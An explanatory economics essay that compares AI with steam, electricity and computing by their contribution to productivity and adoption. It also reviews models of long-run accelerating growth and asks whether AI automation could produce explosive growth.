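| Time from invention to wide use | About 60 years, from Watt's patent until steam matched water power | About 35 years, from the first factory motors to half of factory power | About 30 years, from the microprocessor to a computer in half of homes |
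| Peak contribution to growth | 0.38 points a year, 1850–70 | 0.98 points a year, 1919–29 | 1.86 points a year, 1996–2000 |
| Main sources | Crafts | Jovanovic and Rousseau; Devine; Crafts | Jovanovic and Rousseau; Crafts |

Computers fell in price about ten times as fast as electricity, but at their peak they contributed only about twice as much to growth. Steam and electricity became cheaper at similar rates, yet electricity's peak contribution was more than double steam's. The price of electricity leaves out improvements in motors, so the real gap between the price declines of electricity and computers is somewhat smaller, though not nearly enough to change the comparison.

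Growth accounting explains part of this. A technology's contribution to growth depends on how fast it improves and on its share of the economy. A 29% yearly increase in something that earns 1% of national income adds about as much to growth as a 3% increase in something that earns 10%. The rest depends on reorganisation, such as the redesign of factories in the 1920s, and reorganisation doesn't speed up just because the machines improve faster.

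Rapid improvement can even delay adoption. By Jovanovic and Rousseau's measure, businesses took up computers more slowly than they had taken up electricity. One explanation they suggest is that buyers had good reason to wait if they expected computers to be much cheaper the next year. The table also makes the adoption of computers look faster by starting with the microprocessor. Computers took about 50 years to come into wide use, counting from the first commercial models of the early 1950s.

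The technologies that added more to growth each year had shorter peaks, so their total gains were about the same size. Steam added 0.38 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker for twenty years, which raised output per worker by about 8% in total. Electricity added about 10% over its ten-year peak, and computing added about 10% in the five years from 1996 to 2000.

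## Is AI a revolution by the same measures?

AI has reached ordinary users faster than personal computers or the internet did, and American spending on it is approaching the scale of the nineteenth-century railway booms, but its effect on productivity still looks small. This pattern is consistent with both the early years of a general-purpose technology and a technology that never does much for growth.

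### Many users, shallow use

About 25% of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). The figure was about 9% in mid-2025, but much of the increase came from a change in the survey. The Census Bureau used to ask whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services, but since November 2025 it has asked about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that uses AI only to write its adverts now counts, for example. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI last winter under the new question, so the real increase was about 7 percentage points in a year.

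The 18% of firms that used AI employed 32% of workers, because large firms use it more. But 57% of those firms used it in three or fewer business functions. Gallup found a similar pattern among employees in August 2026: 53% used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day.

Use by individuals has grown faster. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, report that 45% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using it by late 2024. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* gives 62% for May 2026. The Harvard Gazette (2024) provides earlier figures from the same research team for comparison:

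| Technology | Time since the first mass-market product | Share of people using it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 3 years | 20% |
| Internet | 2 years | 20% |
| Generative AI | Under 2 years | Nearly 40% |
| Generative AI | 3½ years | 62% |

This comparison favours AI, because an early personal computer was a major purchase, whereas ChatGPT was free and ran on devices that people already owned. Only about a quarter of AI users, or roughly 15% of adults, use it every day. In 2024 Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated that AI assisted just 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours in the US. Surveys disagree about whether use at work is still growing. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that one shows a recent fall, while two others show a continued rise towards 50%.

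### Railway-sized investment

American railway investment grew from 0.2% of GDP in 1830 to a peak of 2.6% in 1854, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a paper by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers. The historian Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, puts railway investment during the boom of the 1870s at 2% to 3% of GDP.

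Estimates of AI investment as a share of US GDP depend on what is counted. Epoch AI's *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) gives about 0.8% for the first quarter of 2026. UA.News' *Банк Goldman Sachs оцінив перевищення тренду зайнятості на дата-центрах у 319 тис* (2026) reports a newer Goldman Sachs figure of 2.1%. Goldman Sachs counts the whole increase in equipment investment since 2022, while Epoch AI counts only computer spending above the earlier trend. By Goldman Sachs' figure, AI investment has reached the lower end of the range for the 1870s railway boom. But railways lasted for decades, while AI chips go out of date within several years, so companies will have to keep spending to maintain what they have built.

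The Council of Economic Advisers calculates that AI investment added 1.3 percentage points to annualised GDP growth in the first half of 2025, and argues that this seems to rule out the lowest estimates of AI's economic effect. But the Council confuses the cost of building AI with the benefit of using it. A data centre adds to GDP while people are building it, even if nobody ever finds a good use for it.

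Much of the equipment also comes from abroad, and imports don't count towards American output. In IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs*, the economist Jason Furman estimates that the US imports about 75% of its data-centre investment, and that the boom adds 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points to growth. Goldman Sachs' chief economist expects this boost to peak by early 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026).

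Sales are better evidence than investment that customers find AI useful. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times as much as a year earlier. Quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow 4.7-fold in a year.

It is much less certain that sales will cover the spending. The economist Jared Bernstein puts the industry's revenue at just under $300 billion and thinks it would need $2 trillion to $3 trillion to justify its plans to 2030. Goldman Sachs estimates that the biggest cloud companies could break even with about $300 billion a year. AI could still be useful even if profits are low. In *A conversation with Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman* (Krugman, 2026), Furman points out that customers can easily switch from one AI model to another. Competition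 could then give customers most of the benefit, as often happened with railways.

### Productivity has risen, but probably not because of AI

Output per hour in American business has grown 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Even if AI had caused the entire 0.7-point increase, it would have contributed less than electricity did in the 1920s (0.98 points) or computing did in the late 1990s (1.86 points).

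AI can't have caused much of the improvement, which began before most firms had heard of ChatGPT. Productivity growth has also slowed as AI use has spread. It was 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, according to revised figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), and 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. The 3.6% in The Tribune's headline is one quarter's growth expressed as a yearly rate, and such figures are unreliable. For example, the government first estimated second-quarter growth at 1.4% and later revised it to 2.1%.

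The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI's gains were finally visible, citing his own estimate that productivity grew 2.7% in 2025. The official figure is now 2.3%. Federal Reserve staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far, although they expect it to become large and lasting.

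Studies of companies support the Fed economists. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. More than 80% reported that AI had affected neither productivity nor employment at their firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or nearly 0.5% a year. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported any effect from AI on operating profit, a share little changed from the year before.

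In Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity*, 65% of employees whose organisations had introduced AI said it had helped their productivity. Gallup finds that the gains seem to come more in individual tasks than in how whole workplaces run. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) measures the benefit for 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where AI should be useful. Users saved about 3% of their working time, a little over an hour a week, with no significant change in their pay or hours.

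### The productivity J-curve

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that a valuable technology might at first do nothing for productivity, or even seem to reduce it, because firms have to invest in things that national statistics mostly leave out, such as retraining staff, cleaning up data and redesigning jobs.

Suppose a company has 100 employees, each of whom makes one unit a year. It moves some of them to reorganising its work around AI. By the second year, those still making units are 2% more productive than at the start. The gain rises to 8% in the third year and 15% in the fourth.

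| Year | Staff making products | Staff reorganising | Units made | Official productivity growth | Growth if reorganising counted as output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 0 | 100 | | |
| 1 | 95 | 5 | 95 | −5% | 0% |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 92 | −3% | 2% |
| 3 | 95 | 5 | 103 | 12% | 6% |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 115 | 12% | 6% |

Official statistics count all 100 employees as an input every year but don't count the new way of working as output, so productivity appears to fall. Once the staff return to making products, the company benefits from an asset that the statistics never recorded, and productivity growth looks faster than it is. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a letter J.

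For a whole economy, the approximate relationship is:

measured growth = true growth − (unrecorded investment's share of output × its growth) + (unrecorded capital's share of income × its growth)

The subtracted term is larger at first, when firms are rapidly increasing this investment but have built up little capital. The added term catches up as the capital accumulates. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the missing investment associated with computer hardware and software would put the level of US total factor productivity 15.9% above the official figure by the end of 2017.

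Goldman Sachs economists think the same thing is happening now, according to Semafor's *AI spending likely higher than suggested*. They believe spending on software and reorganisation is rising alongside spending on data centres and other infrastructure, which was $400 billion last year and is likely to be $700 billion this year. If the unrecorded spending also rose by $300 billion, and all of it took place in the US, official figures would understate this year's growth by about 0.9 percentage points. That is an upper limit, since some of the spending is in other countries and US statistics already count much software as investment. Even so, the missing growth could be larger than any effect economists have yet found in the official figures.

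### How to tell "delayed" from "small"

People can use the J-curve to excuse disappointing results today, because the theory puts the benefits in the future. But it also makes predictions that a weak technology would not fulfil.

Firms that adopted AI early should first fall behind similar firms and later overtake them. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), a study of US manufacturers by Kristina McElheran and colleagues, found that adopters lost productivity at first and that the earlier ones later grew faster. This is good evidence that delays occur, but the study covers older kinds of AI, such as systems that inspect products or predict machine failures.

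Productivity growth should also speed up most in the industries that use AI most, as it did in the American industries that gave each machine its own electric motor. So far there is little sign of this. A US Bureau of Economic Analysis study, reported by TechInformed, found that early adopters' reasons for using AI didn't consistently match what later happened in their industries.

The clearest evidence for a small effect would be firms that had finished reorganising, used AI every day in most of their functions, and still did no better than their competitors. Few such firms exist yet. If business adoption keeps rising by 7 points a year, half of American businesses will be using AI by about 2030. By then, many early adopters will have had five years or more to reorganise. If heavy users were still doing no better than light users, it would be hard to explain that as a delay.

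### Acemoglu's calculation

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He used a standard result in economics:

gain in total factor productivity = share of the economy's tasks that AI changes × average cost saving on those tasks

He took his inputs from the research available at the time:

| Input | Value | Where it came from |
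|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could help with, weighted by value | 19.9% | Ratings of what GPT-4 and related software could do |
| Share of those worth automating within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | The average of two experiments, on customer support and on writing |

Multiplying the first two gives 4.6% of the economy's tasks. Labour is a little over half the cost of those tasks, so a 27% saving in labour reduces their total cost by about 14.4%. The gain is 4.6% × 14.4%, or 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu reduced this to 0.53% because the experiments tested tasks with clear answers, and AI would save less on harder ones. With the extra investment AI would encourage, he expected GDP to be 0.9% to 1.6% higher after ten years.

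All three inputs describe the AI of about 2023. Models can now complete many tasks that were rated as beyond them. The computer-vision study covered systems that each business would have to pay to adapt, whereas a language model comes ready to use. The price of a given level of ability has also been falling 5-fold to 10-fold a year. The saving per task has probably risen too, though the evidence is weaker. In METR's trials, programmers lost time using AI in early 2025 but showed an uncertain gain by the end of that year.

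Doubling all three inputs would multiply the result by eight, to 5.3% over ten years. That is about half a percentage point a year, more than steam contributed at its peak but only about half as much as electricity did. With plausible newer inputs, Acemoglu's method can therefore predict a historically important effect, but not growth several times as fast as before.

Acemoglu's formula leaves out new products and faster scientific research, which he thought unlikely to matter much within ten years. This omission is now the weakest part of the estimate. Carollo and colleagues think AI already appears to be speeding up research and development. Acemoglu still expects modest effects. In October 2026, he estimated that AI would cause net job losses of less than 2% to 4% over five years.

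Other forecasts are much higher. The Council of Economic Advisers lists forecasts of 7% over ten years from Goldman Sachs and 20% to 45% from Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues. Spread over a decade, the first would add 0.7 percentage points a year to growth, and the second 1.8 to 3.8 points. The highest estimates assume that AI affects every industry. But the investor Marc Andreessen, who co-leads the Federal Reserve's task force on AI, argues in the Cato Institute's *Marc Andreessen’s Comments Make the Case for a Rules-Based Fed* that government rules will keep AI from spreading quickly in health care, education and housing, which make up a large part of the economy.

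### Four views of what AI is

The economist Carlota Perez counts five technological revolutions, the last of which is the information revolution. She argued in 2024 that AI is a major development within that revolution and not a new one, because it runs on the chips, networks and data that computing had already produced and hasn't changed the pace at which hardware gets cheaper. Her argument is persuasive as history, although railways also depended on an existing technology, the steam engine, and she counts them as part of a new revolution. It is a poor guide to what AI will do, because ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote, while a trained model can do tasks for which nobody knows how to write the instructions.

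The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to be as important as electricity and to take about as long. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes three stages: progress in AI methods, the creation of useful products, and the slow process of people and organisations changing how they work. A better model speeds up only the first stage. Their example is a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The current figures fit their account well, since adoption is broad, use is shallow and the effect on national productivity is small. They think a "normal" technology can still change the world, so they disagree with the enthusiasts mainly about speed and whether people will stay in control.

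Others compare AI with the Industrial Revolution itself. In *The Second Machine Age* (2014), Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee argue that steam power overcame the limits of human muscle and that digital technology is doing the same for the mind. Since most people in rich countries now earn their living by thinking or communicating, machines that can do such work should affect more of the economy than steam did. Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chairman, says that AI could speed up the production of ideas and so keep growth "substantially higher than the long-run average" (Rugaber, 2026, *Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*).

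The Council of Economic Advisers' paper takes its title from the historical "Great Divergence", when industrialising countries pulled ahead of the rest. The Council argues that if AI is as transformative as the Industrial Revolution, the countries that lead in AI might pull ahead too. Most of the forecasts listed in the paper don't support that comparison, because they are below its own figure of about 14% for how much information technology raised US GDP. The paper also leaves out AI that could do everything people can, which would be the most likely to bring change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

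Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that AI could be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and perhaps ten times faster. Taken literally, ten times the gain in a tenth of the time means 100 times the pace. British income per head grew about 0.5% a year from 1700 to 1870, so by his claim incomes would have to grow about 50% a year. Hassabis surely didn't intend such an exact calculation, but productivity is now growing about 2% a year, far below that pace.

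Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a more specific argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is better than most leading scientists and works faster than any of them. Experiments, clinical trials and laws would still take time, so he expects biology to advance only about ten times as fast, making 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. People had to do the inventing and reorganising that earlier technologies required, but an AI of this kind could do much of that work itself. Amodei and Hassabis both sell AI, so their claims call for caution. Their case also depends on abilities that AI only partly has. Models have solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, but they are much weaker at choosing what to research.

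### Where the four views really differ

All four views could call AI "transformative", so the word alone does little to distinguish them. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that one earlier definition required "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" but left "radical" undefined. They replace it with three grades, each requiring a change that nobody could practically reverse.

"Narrowly transformative" AI changes one area of life, as nuclear weapons changed war. "Transformative" AI changes most important areas, as electricity did, and a general rise in productivity is one of the main signs of such a change. "Radically transformative" AI changes human progress, as measured, by as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

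| View | Grade | Expected timescale |
|---|---|---|
| AI continues the computing revolution | Transformative, as part of computing | Decades, already under way |
| AI is a normal general-purpose technology | Transformative | Decades |
| AI equals the Industrial Revolution | Radically transformative | Usually decades |
| AI is larger and faster than that | Radically transformative | 5 to 10 years for the first large effects |

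The first two views differ mainly in whether historians will treat AI as a separate revolution. Both are compatible with a productivity surge like that of the 1920s or the 1990s, followed by a return to ordinary growth, whereas the third requires the faster growth to last.

AI has probably reached the lowest grade in programming and mathematics, where few people would now go back to working without it. It hasn't yet produced the general rise in productivity that would be the best sign of the middle grade. Current figures can't rule out the highest grade, because Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define all three by what a technology has the potential to do. They think no single invention has ever had such a large effect by itself, but suggest AI might, because it is a method for producing many different technologies.

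The most important disagreement is over whether people or AI will reorganise workplaces around the technology. Factory owners took forty years to make good use of electric motors because people had to redesign the factories. If people also have to redesign every office and hospital around AI, Narayanan and Kapoor's timetable is the best guide. AI could spread much faster if it can do most of the redesign itself, but the need for new buildings, clinical trials and changes in the law would still slow it down.

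## Has economic growth been speeding up throughout history, and could AI extend the pattern?

The world economy now doubles in about two decades, while its earliest doublings probably took thousands of years. Some economists see this as one long acceleration, in which growth tends to speed up as the economy gets larger. The records from before 1800 are too poor to confirm that, and growth in the richest countries has not sped up since the mid-twentieth century. AI could still start a new acceleration, because machines that replace workers can multiply much faster than people do. How much growth sped up would depend on the tasks that machines can't do.

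### More people, more ideas

Someone has to invent a better plough only once, and then any number of farmers can copy it. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a theory of very long-run growth on this fact:

1. Output depends on technology, A, and population, p. The amount of land is fixed, so extra people add less and less: output = A × pᵅ, with α below 1.
2. For most of history, people had more surviving children whenever income rose above subsistence, until the larger population pushed it back down. If α is two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people.
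3. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, so technology grows at a rate proportional to population: growth rate of A = g × p.

Together these give:

growth rate of population = g × p / (1 − α)

This is hyperbolic growth, the case r = 2 in Ord's growth equation. Twice as many people have twice as many ideas, so the next doubling takes half as long. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) gives a simple example, in which a population of 100 million in AD 1 doubles by 1000, again by 1500, 1750 and 1875, and becomes infinite by about 2000.

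Kremer's population figures follow this pattern roughly until the 1960s:

| Year | World population | Growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% | 15,000 years |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.056% | 1,200 years |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% | 280 years |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.58% | 120 years |
| 1960 | 3 billion | 2.0% | 34 years |

Across 37 periods, annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another. Those with more land, and therefore larger initial populations, developed technology faster.

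Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had fitted a similar curve to population data in 1960. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date they seem to have chosen as a joke. That day has now passed, and the world's population is growing about half as fast as it did in the late 1960s.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson describes the same history as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the last. In a paper he revised in 2000, Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted three such periods to estimates of world output over two million years. For comparison, he added the growth of animal brains before that:

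| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | About 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 140-fold |

If the next growth mode is faster by a similar factor, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks (6.3 years divided by each of these numbers). Hanson thought the change could come within a century and suggested that it might begin when computers could replace most human labour.

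This is an extrapolation from three ratios, one of which compares brains with economies. It also depends heavily on the choice of model. Hanson also tried a model that adds four exponential curves together. It fits the past almost as well, but its estimates of the next doubling time range from under three weeks to four years.

His preferred model has also done badly since he published it. World output was then doubling about every 15 years, and he explained the gap between that and 6.3 years as a slow transition from farming to industry, which would reach its midpoint in 2020. His equation implies growth of about 5.5% a year by then, but output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of about 3.7% a year.

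### Roodman's model and the year 2047

A plague or a war affects growth long after it ends, because a smaller economy produces fewer ideas. David Roodman, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, wanted a model that included such accidents. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, used an equation that is roughly:

growth rate of output = s × outputᴮ + δ + random shocks

Here s reflects how much of its output the economy reinvests, and δ is the decay rate of what it has built up. The exponent B shows how strongly the economy's size affects its growth rate. If B = 0, growth is exponential. If B = 1, the growth rate is proportional to size, as in Kremer's theory.

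Roodman fitted the equation to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. For 10,000 BC, he assumed that 4 million people lived on $400 a year each. The best-fitting value of B was 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half, so the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long.

He then simulated thousands of alternative histories. Output exploded by 3000 BC in one of them and had still not exploded by AD 5000 in others. In simulations that start from actual output in 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

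The date is less certain than that range implies. In Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the median dates range from 2041 to 2060, depending on which years of data he includes. Applying the same equation to population instead of output gives 2175.

Roodman concludes that an economy whose growth rises with its size is unstable. It could expand enormously, though he doesn't expect infinite output, or it could collapse. In one simulation, growth uses up natural resources faster than they recover, and output plunges to zero just as it is about to explode.

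Roodman also tested the model by fitting it to the data up to each date and predicting the next figure. Output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. Each figure since 1990 has been well below the median prediction. The simple curve in his charts shows output reaching $500 trillion in 2037, which would require average growth of about 11% a year from 2019. The model therefore describes twelve thousand years reasonably well, but it predicts poorly for the Industrial Revolution and the present, the two periods that matter most for a forecast.

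### Guesswork before 1800

All three studies rely on estimates of how many people were alive thousands of years ago. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) calls the method behind all six datasets it considered "educated guess-work". In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what appears to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

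Small errors in population estimates can turn apparent acceleration into a slowdown for long stretches of history. In Kremer's table, population doubled about every 1,850 years between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and about every 1,130 years from then until 1500. But the AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, accepts that the AD 1 estimate of 170 million could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true figure was 255 million, the doubling times become about 1,670 and 2,040 years, which means growth slowed down.

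Kremer argues that random errors would hide his pattern, not create it. If the estimate for one date is too low, growth after that date looks too fast. Small populations then appear to grow quickly, which is the opposite of what he found. Roodman raised and then lowered all the figures by their published margins of error, which are widest for ancient times. The median date moved only to 2043 or 2050.

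These checks show that growth has sped up overall. It was close to zero in prehistory and is several per cent a year now, and no plausible error could change that. But the checks don't show that growth rose steadily in between, which is what matters for extending the curve into the future.

### A long acceleration or a single break?

Garfinkel argues that a one-off transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as continuous acceleration. On this view, some barrier to growth disappeared and growth then settled at a new rate, so AI would have no long-running acceleration to continue.

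The Industrial Revolution began in Britain, which supports his view. If the number of potential inventors were the main cause of growth, the revolution should probably have begun in China, which had roughly 30 times as many people. Kremer's theory is about the world as a whole, and he allows institutions to make some countries more inventive than others. But if institutions can outweigh a thirtyfold difference in population, a change in institutions could also have caused the speed-up.

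Christiano replies that the more reliable figures, from 1500 onward, show growth rising gradually. In Kremer's data it was 0.25% a year in the sixteenth century, 0.45% in the late eighteenth and 2% in the 1960s, which doesn't look like a single step. He adds that a model with several growth rates has more numbers to adjust, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. But a transition lasting two or three centuries could produce the same figures, and most of the rise came after 1750.

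In his reply to Garfinkel, Roodman accepts that growth may have sped up in episodes, all of which may be in the past. But he argues that Garfinkel mostly tests whether growth is proportional to output (B = 1), while any value of B above zero still leads to infinity. Separate episodes don't rule out another one either, as Hanson's forecast shows. In *A note on historical economic growth* on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

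History is therefore weak evidence that growth will accelerate again. It is better evidence that growth rates can change greatly, since anyone who extended the growth trend of 1700 to 1900 would have been badly wrong.

### How smaller families broke the loop

The lack of recent acceleration is a more serious problem for the theory, because the modern data are good. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, and that rate has shown no lasting upward trend. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968.

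Some economists think even constant exponential growth is too optimistic. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that total factor productivity rises by roughly the same amount each year, and that this amount increased only around 1650, 1830 and 1930. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2% at first but by only 1% once it reaches 200. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds the same pattern across countries and periods, and finds that professional forecasters' predictions fit it too.

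Kremer attributed the end of the acceleration to falling birth rates. As technological progress sped up, population could no longer grow fast enough to hold income at subsistence, so people became richer. Richer parents tend to have fewer children, partly because their time is worth more and they invest more in each child's education. Output kept rising, but this no longer led to more people and therefore more inventors.

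He also considered the possibility that inventions get harder to find as technology advances. With the values he thinks fit both ancient and modern history, the result is simple:

long-run growth rate of technology = 2 × growth rate of population

Technology grows 2% a year if population grows 1% a year, but its growth fades towards zero if population stops growing. Under the same theory, growth is therefore explosive when extra output creates extra people, and fades when it doesn't.

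Rich countries have put off the slowdown by giving research a larger share of their workers, but that share can't keep rising forever.

### How AI could restart it

If AI systems can do workers' jobs, companies can use their profits to buy more of these systems. Extra output would then produce extra workers and researchers, as it did when people lived near subsistence, but without the wait for children to grow up. A workforce that grows 1% a year takes 70 years to double, while the combined computing power of the world's AI chips more than doubled in the year to mid-2026.

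Today, adding machines without adding workers brings diminishing returns. If capital earns 40% of income, as in the growth accounting for Britain, doubling the machines raises output by only 2^0.4, or about 1.3 times. If machines could do all the work, doubling them would double output. Ignoring wear and tear, growth would then be:

growth rate = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of machines

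If an economy reinvests 25% of its output and each dollar of machines produces 40 cents of output a year, output grows 10% a year, even without new inventions. If better technology raises the 40 cents to 80, growth rises to 20%. In such an economy, continuing improvement in technology makes growth accelerate.

Land and other natural resources would still be scarce, and ideas might get harder to find. Roodman's technical paper examines a case where natural resources account for a tenth of production and the economy can expand all other inputs. To prevent explosive growth, each 1% improvement in technology would have to reduce the progress from each dollar of research by about 9%. He estimates that the actual figure for the United States since 1930 is about 3%. On those assumptions, research could get much harder and growth would still accelerate.

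Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, review the arguments for and against the idea that AI could make economic growth about ten times as fast, or roughly 30% a year, which would double output in under three years. In favor, they point to the returns to a workforce that can expand with output, how quickly such a workforce could grow, and the one-time jump in output if companies automated many jobs within a short period.

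They consider nine objections, including regulation, the difficulty of making AI do what people want, and shortages of land, energy and equipment. They think none of these decisively rules out explosive growth, but that high confidence in it is unwarranted. Their conclusion applies only to AI that can replace people in most kinds of work, which the AI of late 2026 can't yet do reliably.

### The task that stays slow

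Suppose an economy makes one product, and each unit takes 100 hours of work. AI can take over tasks that need 90 of those hours, and it halves their cost every year. The other 10 hours go on a task only people can do, such as hands-on repairs, and people get 1% faster at it each year. The total hours available stay the same.

| Year | Cost of automated tasks (hours) | Cost of the human task (hours) | Output compared with the start | Growth in that year | Human task's share of cost |
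|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | 10 | 1 | | 10% |
| 1 | 45 | 9.9 | 1.8 times | 82% | 18% |
| 3 | 11.3 | 9.7 | 4.8 times | 54% | 46% |
| 5 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 8.1 times | 24% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 9.1 | 10.9 times | 2% | 99% |
| 15 | Almost 0 | 8.6 | 11.6 times | 1% | Almost 100% |

By the fifteenth year, AI is still improving as fast as ever, but this adds little to growth because nearly all the cost now comes from the human task. The whole economy therefore grows at about 1%, the rate at which that task improves. Economists call this effect Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied it to AI, arguing that essential tasks that are hard to improve can hold back growth even when machines do most of the others.

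Output still rises 11-fold in the first ten years of the example, or about 27% a year. A bottleneck like this rules out endless acceleration, but not a short period of explosive growth. A larger bottleneck would allow much less growth. If the human task had taken 50 of the original 100 hours, even free and instant AI could only have doubled output, apart from the slow 1% gains. The limit disappears if AI later learns to do the human task.

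The example assumes the product needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions. If producers could use cheap automated work in place of the human task, they would avoid much of the bottleneck. The central question is therefore how easily computing can replace other inputs.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017; journal version 2021), Nordhaus used American data to examine whether the economy is approaching a "singularity", in which improvements in information technology make growth rise without limit. He argues that this can happen only if information can easily replace labour, energy and materials in production. If it can't, even very rapid progress in computing will eventually make no difference to growth.

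One set of tests uses data on consumer spending. When something gets cheaper, people usually buy more of it, but they may still spend less on it overall. If consumers readily switch to whatever is getting cheaper, products with falling prices should take a growing share of spending. Nordhaus compared changes in price and spending for 89 kinds of goods and services from 1929 to 2012 and found that spending generally shifted towards products whose prices had risen, as it does towards the human task in the example.

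If consumers switched easily between products, growth would rise only to the rate of the fastest-improving industry, so unlimited acceleration would have to come from production. In that case, companies would spend a growing share of their money on computing, and productivity growth would keep rising. Nordhaus concluded from his tests as a whole that the singularity is not near.

Figures from 2026 show only the first of those two signs. AI investment has grown quickly as a share of the American economy, but productivity is still growing more slowly than it did from 1995 to 2004.

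Past data can't settle how easily future AI will replace people, because nearly all of Nordhaus's evidence comes from a time when computers could do only narrow parts of most jobs. A switch to fast growth could also be hard to see at first. In Christiano's example, an automated part of the economy doubles every one to two years. When it makes up 1% of the economy, it adds about half a percentage point a year to growth, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary good year. When it reaches 10%, it adds about 5 points a year, and a year or two later about 10.
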